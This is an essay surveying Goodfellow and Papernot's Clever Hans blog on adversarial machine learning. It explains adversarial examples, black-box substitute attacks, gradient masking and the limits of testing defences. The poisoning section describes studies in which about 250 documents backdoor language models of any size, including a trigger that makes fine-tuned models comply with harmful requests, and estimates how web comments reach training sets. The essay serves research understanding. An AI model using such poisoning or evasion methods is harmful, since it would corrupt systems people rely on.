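# The cleverhans.io Essays of Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, 2016 to 2018

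## The blog, the attacks it described and how it reached readers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an opponent can make a learning system give wrong answers, leak secrets or stop working, and how its builders can prevent this. A learning system gets its behaviour from examples rather than programmed rules, which gives an attacker openings that ordinary software does not have. The attacker can tamper with the examples or look for inputs that the system learned to handle wrongly. Between December 2016 and April 2018, two researchers in the field, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, wrote four essays about these problems on their Clever Hans blog.

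When the blog began, Goodfellow was a research scientist at OpenAI and Papernot was a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University with a Google fellowship in security. By 2018 Goodfellow had moved to the Google Brain research group. Before starting the blog, they had created CleverHans, an open-source library (a collection of ready-made code) for measuring how easily an attacker can fool a model. They intended to use the blog to share news about the library and ideas "not yet concrete enough for traditional academic publishing".

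The name comes from Clever Hans, a celebrity horse of the early twentieth century whose trainer claimed he could do arithmetic, as *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) notes in its entry on the library. Hans could not count, but he gave right answers by reading involuntary cues from his questioners. A model can similarly pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

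The four joint essays were these:

- Papernot and Goodfellow, in *Breaking things is easy* (16 December 2016), introduced the main kinds of attack and the words for them.
- *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (15 February 2017) asks why defences against doctored inputs kept failing.
- *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (14 June 2017) argues that testing cannot show a model to be secure.
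- *Privacy and machine learning: two unexpected allies?* (29 April 2018) argues that protecting the people in the training data can go together with learning well.

Goodfellow wrote nothing for the blog after its fourth post. Papernot became a professor at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and the site now belongs to his research group, the CleverHans Lab. The lab lists fourteen later posts, all written or co-written by Papernot, on subjects such as using a model's answers to steal it and removing the influence of some training data from a model.

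### The vocabulary of the first essay

A few years before 2016, machine learning models often failed at tasks like recognising objects even when nobody was attacking them. Models then began to beat people on some ordinary inputs, and Papernot and Goodfellow thought the failures worth studying were now the ones that somebody caused on purpose. They used a Unix textbook's definition of a secure system as one that people can depend on to behave as expected. Nobody can guarantee that against every conceivable opponent, so any guarantee needs a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Most machine learning up to then had a very weak threat model, which assumed that inputs came from nature rather than from an opponent.

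A threat model includes when an attacker can interfere and how much access they have. They may interfere during training, while the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are being adjusted to fit the examples, or at inference, when the finished model processes new inputs. Attackers who can see the model's architecture and parameters are in a white-box setting, while those who can only send inputs and read the outputs are in a black-box setting.

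For the attacker's aims the essay borrows a triad from information security, with the initials CIA:

- **Confidentiality.** Doctors would gain from a published model that makes diagnoses from medical records, but a malicious reader must not be able to recover the records of the patients who helped to train it. Papernot and Goodfellow remark that in machine learning this property is better thought of as privacy.
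- **Integrity.** The attacker changes the model's predictions. Spammers do this when they write messages that a filter will take for legitimate mail.
- **Availability.** The attacker stops the system from doing its job. Somebody might place an object beside the road that confuses a self-driving car so badly that it goes into a failsafe mode and pulls over.

The essay classes all tampering with training data as an attack on integrity. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field by Biggio and Roli of the University of Cagliari, uses that class only for tampering that plants one particular mistake. It classes tampering that makes the model wrong as often as possible as an attack on availability, because legitimate users can no longer rely on the model.

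### Adversarial examples and membership inference

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model give a wrong output. The essay illustrates this with a photograph of a panda from an earlier paper that Goodfellow co-wrote. After a faint pattern that looks like noise is added, people still see a panda, but the model classifies the image as a gibbon. The added pattern is called the perturbation. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute it using methods that the second essay discusses.

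Papernot and Goodfellow describe a longer attack for someone who doesn't have the model's parameters. The attacker sends the target model chosen inputs, records its answers, and trains a substitute model to imitate them. The attacker then makes adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the target. This works because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, even when the two differ in architecture or training data. Spammers and people trying to push a web page up a search ranking are in roughly this position, since they can see the results of a filter or ranking but not how they are produced.

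Membership inference is an attack on privacy in which the attacker has a record, say one patient's file, and tries to work out from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. If everyone in the training data had a certain illness, learning that the patient's file was included reveals the diagnosis. The attacker relies on the model's confidence as a clue. In the essay's short account, the attacker uses gradients (the direction and rate at which the output changes as the input changes) to search for points that the model classifies with very high confidence. Someone making adversarial examples uses the same gradients to lower the model's confidence in the right answer. The essay also gives a simpler example of a leak. A smartphone keyboard that learns from its users should not suggest one person's private phrase to strangers unless a large number of people have typed it. Defences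 against such leaks usually require some randomness in the learning itself, which is the subject of the fourth essay.

### Poisoning, in 2016 and since

Poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The essay explains it with a story in which Professor Moriarty arranges for Sherlock Holmes to receive a pair of distinctive boots. Holmes wears them around the policemen he helps, and they learn to connect the boots with him. Moriarty then commits a crime wearing an identical pair.

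Papernot and Goodfellow then define the attack as changing training points to increase the model's errors once it is in use, which does not quite fit the story. Moriarty plants a single association that has no effect until the boots turn up, and he doesn't make the police worse at their work in general. Researchers now call this kind of attack a backdoor, and the boots would be its trigger.

General damage came first. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov showed how to poison a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest gap it can find. Biggio and Roli give the general form of the attacker's problem:

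$$\max_{D_c}\; L(D_{val}, w^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{*} \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D_c,\, w)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of poisoned points, $D_{tr}$ the clean training data, $w$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a measure of error. The second half describes the victim's training run, which finds the parameters that give the least error on the clean and poisoned data together. The first half describes the attacker's choice of poison, which aims to make those parameters do as badly as possible on untouched data, $D_{val}$. Every change to the poison calls for a new training run. For a support vector machine, however, the victim's half is convex, which means roughly that it has a single minimum, and the attacker can replace the whole run with the equations that hold there. The essay concludes that convexity lets the attacker find exactly the most harmful points. That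 seems too strong, because the attacker's half has many local maxima, and Biggio and Roli describe the search as a climb to one of them.

Deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most modern AI, offer no such shortcut, and the essay called poisoning them effectively an open problem. In August 2017, in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Wongrassamee, Biggio, Roli and others computed the gradient they needed by running the training procedure in reverse, which reduced the computation enough to make attacks on neural networks practical. They also found that poisoned examples transfer between learning algorithms, as adversarial examples do. A year later, Biggio and Roli still called the work on deep networks preliminary, and they illustrated the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 200 clean training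 samples.

Work on backdoors advanced faster because they mostly don't need the optimisation. The strongest evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on far more clean text than the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual data, and ran every configuration three times, which made 72 models.

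Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The team tested each model on 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how improbable the text is. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly degraded.

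The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model trained on the standard amount. Souly and colleagues found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage, which would make large models safer by diluting the poison. The result also held when the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. It held again in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and using a hundred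 times more clean data did little to prevent this.

The open problem of 2016 was never really solved as the essay posed it. The attackers of 2025 succeeded with random gibberish, without looking for the most harmful points.

The threat to commercial models is less clear. The backdoors were simple, the poisoned models did not go through realistic safety training, and further training on clean text slowly wore away the language-switching backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also pointed out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into a particular company's training set.

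Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that difficulty. They simulated an attacker posting comments on public web pages, using saved copies of pages instead of live sites. Of 181,857 pages from a large public web archive, 3.4% carried comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to clean their data. Together, these rates give each attempt about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take around 190,000 attempts, which a program could make far more easily than a person. Even after poisoned text reaches the training set, later training can weaken its effect. When Graf and colleagues trained small models to favour one company over a rival, ordinary instruction tuning removed more of the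 bias from larger models. About 40% of the effect survived in a model of 65 million parameters and under 15% in one of 709 million.

General damage, which is what the essay defined, follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the share, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, with $\varepsilon$ the poisoned fraction. Simple theory predicts $a = 2$, because a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it drifted with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suspect that rare examples are responsible, because they carry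 much of the signal and a learner that is sensitive to them is also sensitive to poison. The experiments needed larger poisoned fractions than the backdoor studies use. Making a large model worse overall still seems to require poisoning a substantial share of its data, whereas Moriarty's trick takes 250 documents.

### How the essays reached readers

OpenAI was the first large channel through which the blog reached readers. On 24 February 2017, nine days after the second essay, it published *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, a post by six authors including Goodfellow and Papernot. The post takes up the second essay's question of why defences fail. It also adds a motive that the first essay lacks, presenting adversarial examples as a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers could work on at once, when much of that field's thinking concerned systems far more intelligent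 than people. The post recommends the CleverHans library to anyone who wants to break their own models, and ends by directing readers to the blog.

In July 2018 Goodfellow and Papernot, with Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University, published an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. The article brought the arguments of the second and third essays to readers in every branch of the subject. The three argued that a determined attacker can defeat known defences, and that testing can establish only a lower bound on the number of inputs on which a model fails, while security needs an upper bound. They discussed poisoning in one paragraph, then set it aside as out of scope.

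The library also spread through its contributors. Its technical report had five authors in 2016. The 2018 edition, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), had 26, from 17 universities, companies and institutes. The library was meant to make researchers' results comparable by having everyone run the same reference code. Otherwise, if a team reports that its model withstands 98% of attacks, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is robust or the team programmed the attack badly. To keep results comparable, Papernot and colleagues treated any bug fix that changed a benchmark result as a new major version. Version 2.1.0 contained eleven attacks and one defence, which roughly matches the first essay's summary of the field. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists CleverHans beside several other open-source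 tools for the same purpose.

Policy writers are harder to connect to the blog, and there is only one clear case. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a report for a Berlin think tank, quotes the opening of *Breaking things is easy* in its introduction to establish that machine learning works but breaks easily, and cites the OpenAI post twice. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a Georgetown University primer for policymakers, explains poisoning, adversarial examples and membership inference under the same three headings as the blog: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Lohn's endnotes cite research papers by Goodfellow and Papernot but never the essays. The shared headings don't show whether Lohn drew on the blog, because they are also used in general information security, which is Herpig's source for them.

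### An older field

Someone who first read about attacks on machine learning in *Breaking things is easy* could have thought the subject was very new. The essay cites no attack older than the 2012 poisoning of support vector machines, and its account of adversarial examples begins with a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy, Goodfellow and colleagues.

Biggio and Roli do not name the blog, but they object to this kind of chronology. They date the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, studied how spammers get past filters. Those filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could misspell the words that counted most against the message and add a few that counted in its favor, while keeping the text readable. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues divided attacks into those on training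 and those on the finished model, as the essay does. The first poisoning attacks also date from these years. Nelson and colleagues, for instance, filled spam with ordinary words, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail. In 2013 Biggio's group used gradients to fool both support vector machines and neural networks, including through a substitute model. On this account, deep-learning researchers independently found, often years later, what security researchers already knew.

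Biggio and Roli have a stake in the timeline because much of it consists of their own papers, but the dates for spam and poisoning are not in doubt. Their claim is weaker on adversarial examples in deep networks, where the two groups' work was months apart and had different aims. Biggio's group wanted to evade detectors, while Szegedy's wanted to see what a network had learned. Szegedy's group expected that only visible changes to a picture would change the network's answer, and was surprised that invisible changes were enough. Biggio and Roli report that Goodfellow said in a talk that the two discoveries started from different premises.

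Very little in the first essay was new in December 2016, and Goodfellow and Papernot cited a source for each attack. They had developed the substitute-model attack with four co-authors, but they had already published it as a paper, and Biggio and Roli regard even that attack as a version of their own 2013 work. The essay is a survey, with little sign of the half-formed ideas the blog was meant to air. The library it introduced has a better claim to originality. Goodfellow and Papernot began to argue a position of their own in the second essay.

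## The case that attacking is easier than defending

In early 2017, a little code was enough to fool an image classifier, but nobody knew how to build one that resisted such attacks. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot tried to explain this imbalance, using adversarial examples as their test case. Part of their explanation is that attacks take little work.

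### Computing an adversarial example

Training lowers a model's loss by adjusting its parameters. An attacker can leave the parameters alone and raise the loss by adjusting the input. The cheapest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

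$x$ is an ordinary input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss. For an image, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that pixel brightens. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number and changes every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attack needs only one gradient computation. For the panda image that was misclassified as a gibbon, $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest change in brightness that an 8-bit image can store.

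A linear classifier shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, adds up the results, and answers "yes" when the total is positive. One example scores $+2$. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change takes $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ off the score, so all 1,000 take off 5. The score falls to $-3$ and the answer changes to "no".

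The attack works because all its changes push the score the same way, whereas random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving it by about 0.16. The attack moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs, so an attacker can get the same effect with smaller changes when the image has more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, the error rate rose to 99%.

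Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. One of their networks for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the doctored images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The explanation has not held up completely. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a lot of non-linear behaviour even close to an input, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions. But the attack doesn't depend on the explanation, because it only requires the loss to be higher at the end of the step, whether or not the loss rises in a straight line.

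### The two defences

By 2017 researchers had tried many defences, and Goodfellow and Papernot picked out two of the more successful ones.

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples labelled with the correct answers. If the model classifies a perturbed picture of a cat as a vulture, the trainer adds the picture to the training data with the label "cat". The model's parameters change throughout training, so the trainer has to keep making new examples against the current version. Earlier attacks were too slow for this, but the fast gradient sign method made it practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the ordinary and the perturbed images equal weight in the loss, and the error rate on fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network also became slightly more accurate on ordinary digits. When an attack did succeed, the network's average confidence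 in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, changes the last step of a classifier. That step, the softmax, turns the network's raw class scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image, such as 95% dog and 5% cat. The defender then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

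Defensive distillation looked very effective. On handwritten digits, the success rate of an attack that alters a few chosen pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then tested the fast gradient sign method, whose success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at a distillation temperature of 100.

Most of the defense's effect comes from the last step, resetting the temperature. For the second network to give 95% dog and 5% cat at a temperature of 100, its raw scores must be about 294 apart. At a temperature of 1, the same gap makes the probability of "cat" roughly $10^{-128}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Small changes to the picture leave it at zero, so the attacker's gradient vanishes. But changing the temperature never changes which class has the highest score, so the network gets the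 same images wrong at 1 as at 100.

### Gradient masking

Goodfellow and Papernot explain this kind of failure, called gradient masking, with a thought experiment. Suppose a model outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" for a picture. A tiny change to the picture slightly changes those probabilities, which shows an attacker which changes make "cat" more likely. If the defender then switches the model to output only its top class, a tiny change still gives "airplane", and the attacker learns nothing from it. But the model still classifies every picture as it did before, so the switch makes its mistakes harder to find without removing any of them.

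An attacker can find adversarial examples by using the gradients of a substitute model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) had already done this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service. They couldn't see the model's parameters, and the service returned only the top class, so their attack had worked under the conditions that the thought experiment describes.

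The team drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind's model label them, and trained a substitute on the answers. They then made a shifted copy of each image, moving it in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, and had MetaMind's model label the copies. Each round doubled the collection, giving them 6,400 images after six rounds. The substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made using it. Starting from 150 digits taken from a standard collection raised this to 84.24%. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples, respectively, after 800 queries each. These attacks moved each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). People can see the change but can still read the digits.

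The attacks depend on transferability. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that examples transfer because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that fools one also fools another. To test this, they gave a simple linear classifier examples that had fooled a deep network. When the classifier was fooled too, it chose the same wrong digit as the network 84.6% of the time. The substitute can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, can each stand in for every type of model studied except decision trees.

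Goodfellow and Papernot's most surprising claim is that both of their chosen defences mask gradients by accident. The evidence for this is strong in the case of distillation. Papernot and colleagues used a substitute model to fool distilled models at every temperature they tried. An attacker who has the model's parameters doesn't need a substitute. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the scores going into the softmax, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reached 100% with three new attacks. The February essay came out about half a year after these papers and cites neither, although both strengthen its case against distillation.

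The claim is less secure for adversarial training. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on one-step examples of two sizes, then attacked them directly and through a substitute:

| Size of change in training | Size of change in attack | Success of direct attack | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
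| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

When the model is trained on small changes, the substitute works much better than the direct attack, which indicates masking. This advantage disappears when the model is trained on larger changes, and the substitute then almost never succeeds with changes of the size used in training. The February essay cites this experiment to support its claim about both defences but omits the result for larger changes. The experimenters had concluded that defending against larger changes was more promising.

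Better evidence came in May 2017 from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which Goodfellow and Papernot co-authored. The paper used photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, instead of digits. The team tested a large network trained on one-step adversarial examples and found that a one-step attack worked better when computed without the network's parameters. The network misclassified 26.6% of images when they computed the attack on the network itself, and 36.3% when they computed it on a different, undefended network and transferred it.

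Tramèr and colleagues also worked out how this happens. One-step training rewards a model for having a low loss on whatever the one-step attack produces. A model can achieve this by resisting every small change, or by bending the loss so sharply around each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the attack produces harmless images. Their adversarially trained network did the latter. Its gradients were larger on average than the undefended network's (0.17 against 0.10), but the curvature made them misleading to an attacker. This corrects a detail of the February essay, which supposed that both defences "flatten out the model". An attacker could get around much of the problem by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

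### Whack-a-mole

Goodfellow and Papernot compare defending a model to whack-a-mole, because blocking one attack leaves another open. A model trained on one-step adversarial examples usually resists new ones, but an attacker who takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, usually fools it. A model with a masked gradient resists gradient attacks, but adversarial examples made using a substitute model still fool it. These defences are not adaptive, meaning that they fail once the attacker knows about them and changes method.

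A defender can train on examples from every known attack, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) recommended in *SoK*, a survey of the field, but not on attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The essay leaves out what may be the best argument here, the order of moves. Goodfellow (2018) made this argument in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture to security researchers. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, and usually wins. For example, websites once used distorted letters to keep out bots. Here the websites were the attackers, because they were trying to fool software, but they had to publish their puzzles first, and by 2013 machines could read them. With a deployed classifier, the defender has to commit first by releasing a fixed model, and the attacker can study it for as long as they like before choosing a method. Goodfellow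 called this the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

### Why a general defence is hard

Goodfellow and Papernot give two reasons why nobody had found a defence that works against all attacks. The first is that no theory describes where a model's adversarial examples lie, so a defender has no way to argue that a defence has removed them all. An attacker finds an adversarial example by solving an optimisation problem, such as finding the smallest change to an input that makes the model wrong. For a neural network, this problem is non-linear and non-convex, so it can have many separate solutions with no simple pattern.

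The missing theory mostly doesn't hinder the attacker, who needs only one change that fools the model, while the defender needs to know that there are none. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that a change can fool the model without being the smallest one possible, and simple searches reliably find one that works. Still, the missing theory only explains why defenders can't prove that a defence works. It gives no reason to expect an unproven defence to fail.

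The second reason is that a secure model has to answer well on every input an attacker might send, and models are normally trained on a tiny share of them. Even if each pixel is only black or white, a 28-by-28 image can take about $10^{236}$ forms, and the standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images. Papernot and colleagues explain in their survey that learning theory's guarantees concern the average error on inputs drawn the same way as the training data, so they cover little of the rest. A model could in principle score 100% by that measure and still be wrong throughout regions where ordinary inputs never fall, and an attacker can choose inputs from those regions. Even if a model is wrong on only one input in a thousand, an attacker who finds such an input can also send it repeatedly and make the model fail every time.

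Programmers can prove that a sorting program is correct, even though it has endless possible inputs, because "sorted" has an exact definition. The number of inputs therefore can't be the only reason classifiers are hard to defend. Nobody has an exact definition of "picture of a cat", so a classifier has to generalize from examples, and attackers look for inputs where it does so badly. The lack of a definition, together with the order of moves, is the strongest support for the view that attackers start with an advantage. The essay leaves open whether they must keep it.

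### Cryptography and bombs

Goodfellow and Papernot then compare machine learning with cryptography and physical conflict. In cryptography the defender seems to have the advantage because, given some reasonable assumptions such as correct programming, people can send messages that an eavesdropper cannot read. In physical conflict the attacker seems to have it, because building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that can survive one. They add that the second law of thermodynamics also seems to favour the attacker, because if defending something means keeping it orderly, the defence must eventually fail even without an enemy.

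Cryptography shows that moving first does not by itself make a defender lose. Cryptographers also move first, publishing their methods for everyone to study, and they still have the advantage over attackers. However, they design the function that an attacker must break and choose one whose difficulty rests on a stated mathematical assumption, whereas a classifier's builder has to match a function that already exists in the world. The comparison suggests that defenders of machine learning lack an exact statement of what they must protect and a reason to believe that breaking it is hard. Differential privacy, the subject of the fourth essay, provides such a statement for training data, and its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, which is why Goodfellow and Papernot offer it as a model to follow.

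The comparison to the bomb only illustrates an imbalance. Cities are hard to protect from a bomb because of the energy in its explosion, and nothing similar makes a classifier hard to protect. The comparison to entropy is weaker. It concerns things that wear out, whereas a stored model can be copied exactly. Entropy also needs no attacker, so it cannot show that attackers have the advantage. OpenAI's version of the essay drops both comparisons with little loss to its argument.

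### What testing can establish

If defences keep failing after good test results, the tests may be flawed. Goodfellow and Papernot discuss this problem in their June 2017 essay, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. They define testing as trying a system under various conditions and watching for faults, and verification as producing a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave under a very broad range of conditions.

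Their central point, which the 2018 article repeated, is that testing gives only a lower bound on failures, while security needs an upper bound. Suppose an engineer attacks 1,000 images with the fast gradient sign method and fools the model on 20. At least 20 of the images are vulnerable. A colleague then runs a slower attack on the same images and fools the model on 700, so at least 700 are vulnerable. The first result was correct, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude from it that the model was 98% secure. No number of further attacks can show that at most 700 are vulnerable, because the next attack might succeed on some of the other 300. Only a proof that covers every permitted change to those images could show that. The same thing happened with distillation, where one attack succeeded 0.45% of the time and a later one succeeded 100% of the time.

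For ordinary inputs the contrast is less sharp, because testing can put an upper bound on how often a model fails. If an engineer draws 3,000 inputs at random and the model gets all of them right, the engineer can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand such inputs. This bound holds only while future inputs are drawn the same way, and an attacker picks inputs because they fail. Goodfellow and Papernot therefore accept testing for traditional uses of machine learning but call for verification where there is an opponent. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs". Their argument doesn't depend on whether attackers are ahead, since even if a model were secure, testing couldn't show it. In 2017 the tools for verifying neural networks were at an early stage, and Goodfellow and Papernot admitted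 that "so far we only know how to test".

In its last pages, the same essay recommends the CleverHans library and says that if a defence gets high accuracy against a CleverHans attack, the test "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By the essay's own reasoning, no test can show this. Goodfellow and Papernot had already supplied a counterexample in February, when they named two attacks that distilled models resist, noted that CleverHans included both, and explained why distillation fails anyway.

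In the 2018 article, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot corrected the claim. They wrote that a good result would show that the defence overcomes "this standard implementation of the attack", which is about as much as a shared library can offer. They added that such tests are no substitute for verification. The earlier confidence persisted in the notes to Goodfellow's lecture, dated June 2018, where he told researchers that by benchmarking with CleverHans they could "be sure" that their model was robust to the best known attacks.

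## Whether the attacker's advantage is permanent

In February 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that nobody knew whether resisting adversarial examples was hopeless or whether the best strategy would give the defender the advantage, as in cryptography. A proof that robust models cannot exist would show that the attacker's advantage is permanent. Without such a proof, the answer depends on whether defences work against attackers who know about them, whether researchers can prove robustness for models large enough to be useful, and whether they are studying the right kind of attack.

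### Is robustness impossible in principle?

The obvious candidate for an impossibility proof is David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996. Suppose a model must give each input one of $K$ labels, and every possible assignment of labels to inputs is equally likely. The labels in the training data then carry no information about any other input, so every learning algorithm has the same expected error on new inputs:

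$$\text{expected error} = \frac{K-1}{K}$$

With ten classes, that error rate is 90%, the same as guessing. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to the premise. Under that premise, someone who had seen a blue sky every day for 1,000 years would have to consider a green sky just as likely as a blue one tomorrow.

Goodfellow and Papernot had a similar objection. Wolpert's average includes worlds in which an invisible change to a picture of a cat makes "truck" the right answer. Calling an altered picture an adversarial example assumes that small changes don't change the right answer, which rules those worlds out. The theorem in its usual form therefore does not apply, though they left open whether another version might.

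But their assumption helps the defender little, because it determines the right answer only for images almost identical to the training images, and a new photograph is hardly ever that close to an old one. In June Goodfellow and Papernot singled this out as the difficulty that might prove insurmountable, since a robust model has to be right near legitimate inputs that nobody has seen yet.

The essays also cite a result in the 2016 survey by Papernot and three co-authors. A model restricted to simple rules will do badly on some mix of inputs, however well its builder trains it, and the result assumes that the attacker can choose that mix. Allowing more complicated rules lowers the loss the attacker can force, but a learner usually needs more data to choose well among them. In February Goodfellow and Papernot called this a first no-free-lunch theorem for adversarial examples, and in June a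 "preliminary discussion". The second description fits better, because the result describes a tradeoff and doesn't rule anything out.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2018) found a task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) starts from this task. A model has to guess a hidden label, +1 or −1. One clue agrees with the label 70% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak clues, each of them noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted by 0.03 towards the label. Averaging the weak clues gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But if an attacker moves each one by 0.06 the other way, their average gives the wrong label just as reliably. A model that ignores the weak clues is safe from this attack but only 70% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any model with 99% accuracy on this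 task gets at most 2.3% right under attack.

Dohmatob's own theorem covers many more cases. It assumes that the inputs of a class $k$ are concentrated at least as tightly as Gaussian noise with some standard deviation $\sigma_k$, in a precise sense known as Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Gaussian data meets this condition, as do points spread evenly over a sphere. It also assumes that the classifier makes some mistakes on the class, at a rate $\mathrm{err}_k$. If the attacker may change each of $p$ input values by up to $\epsilon$, the critical size of change is

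$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\mathrm{err}_k}}$$

The model's accuracy falls sharply once perturbations exceed $\epsilon_k$. At twice that size, a model that was 99% accurate on the class is at most 1% accurate. This happens because, when data is concentrated in this way, even a region that holds 1% of it lies close to nearly all the rest, so most inputs are close to one the model misclassifies. Better training barely helps, because cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises $\epsilon_k$ by a factor of only 1.7.

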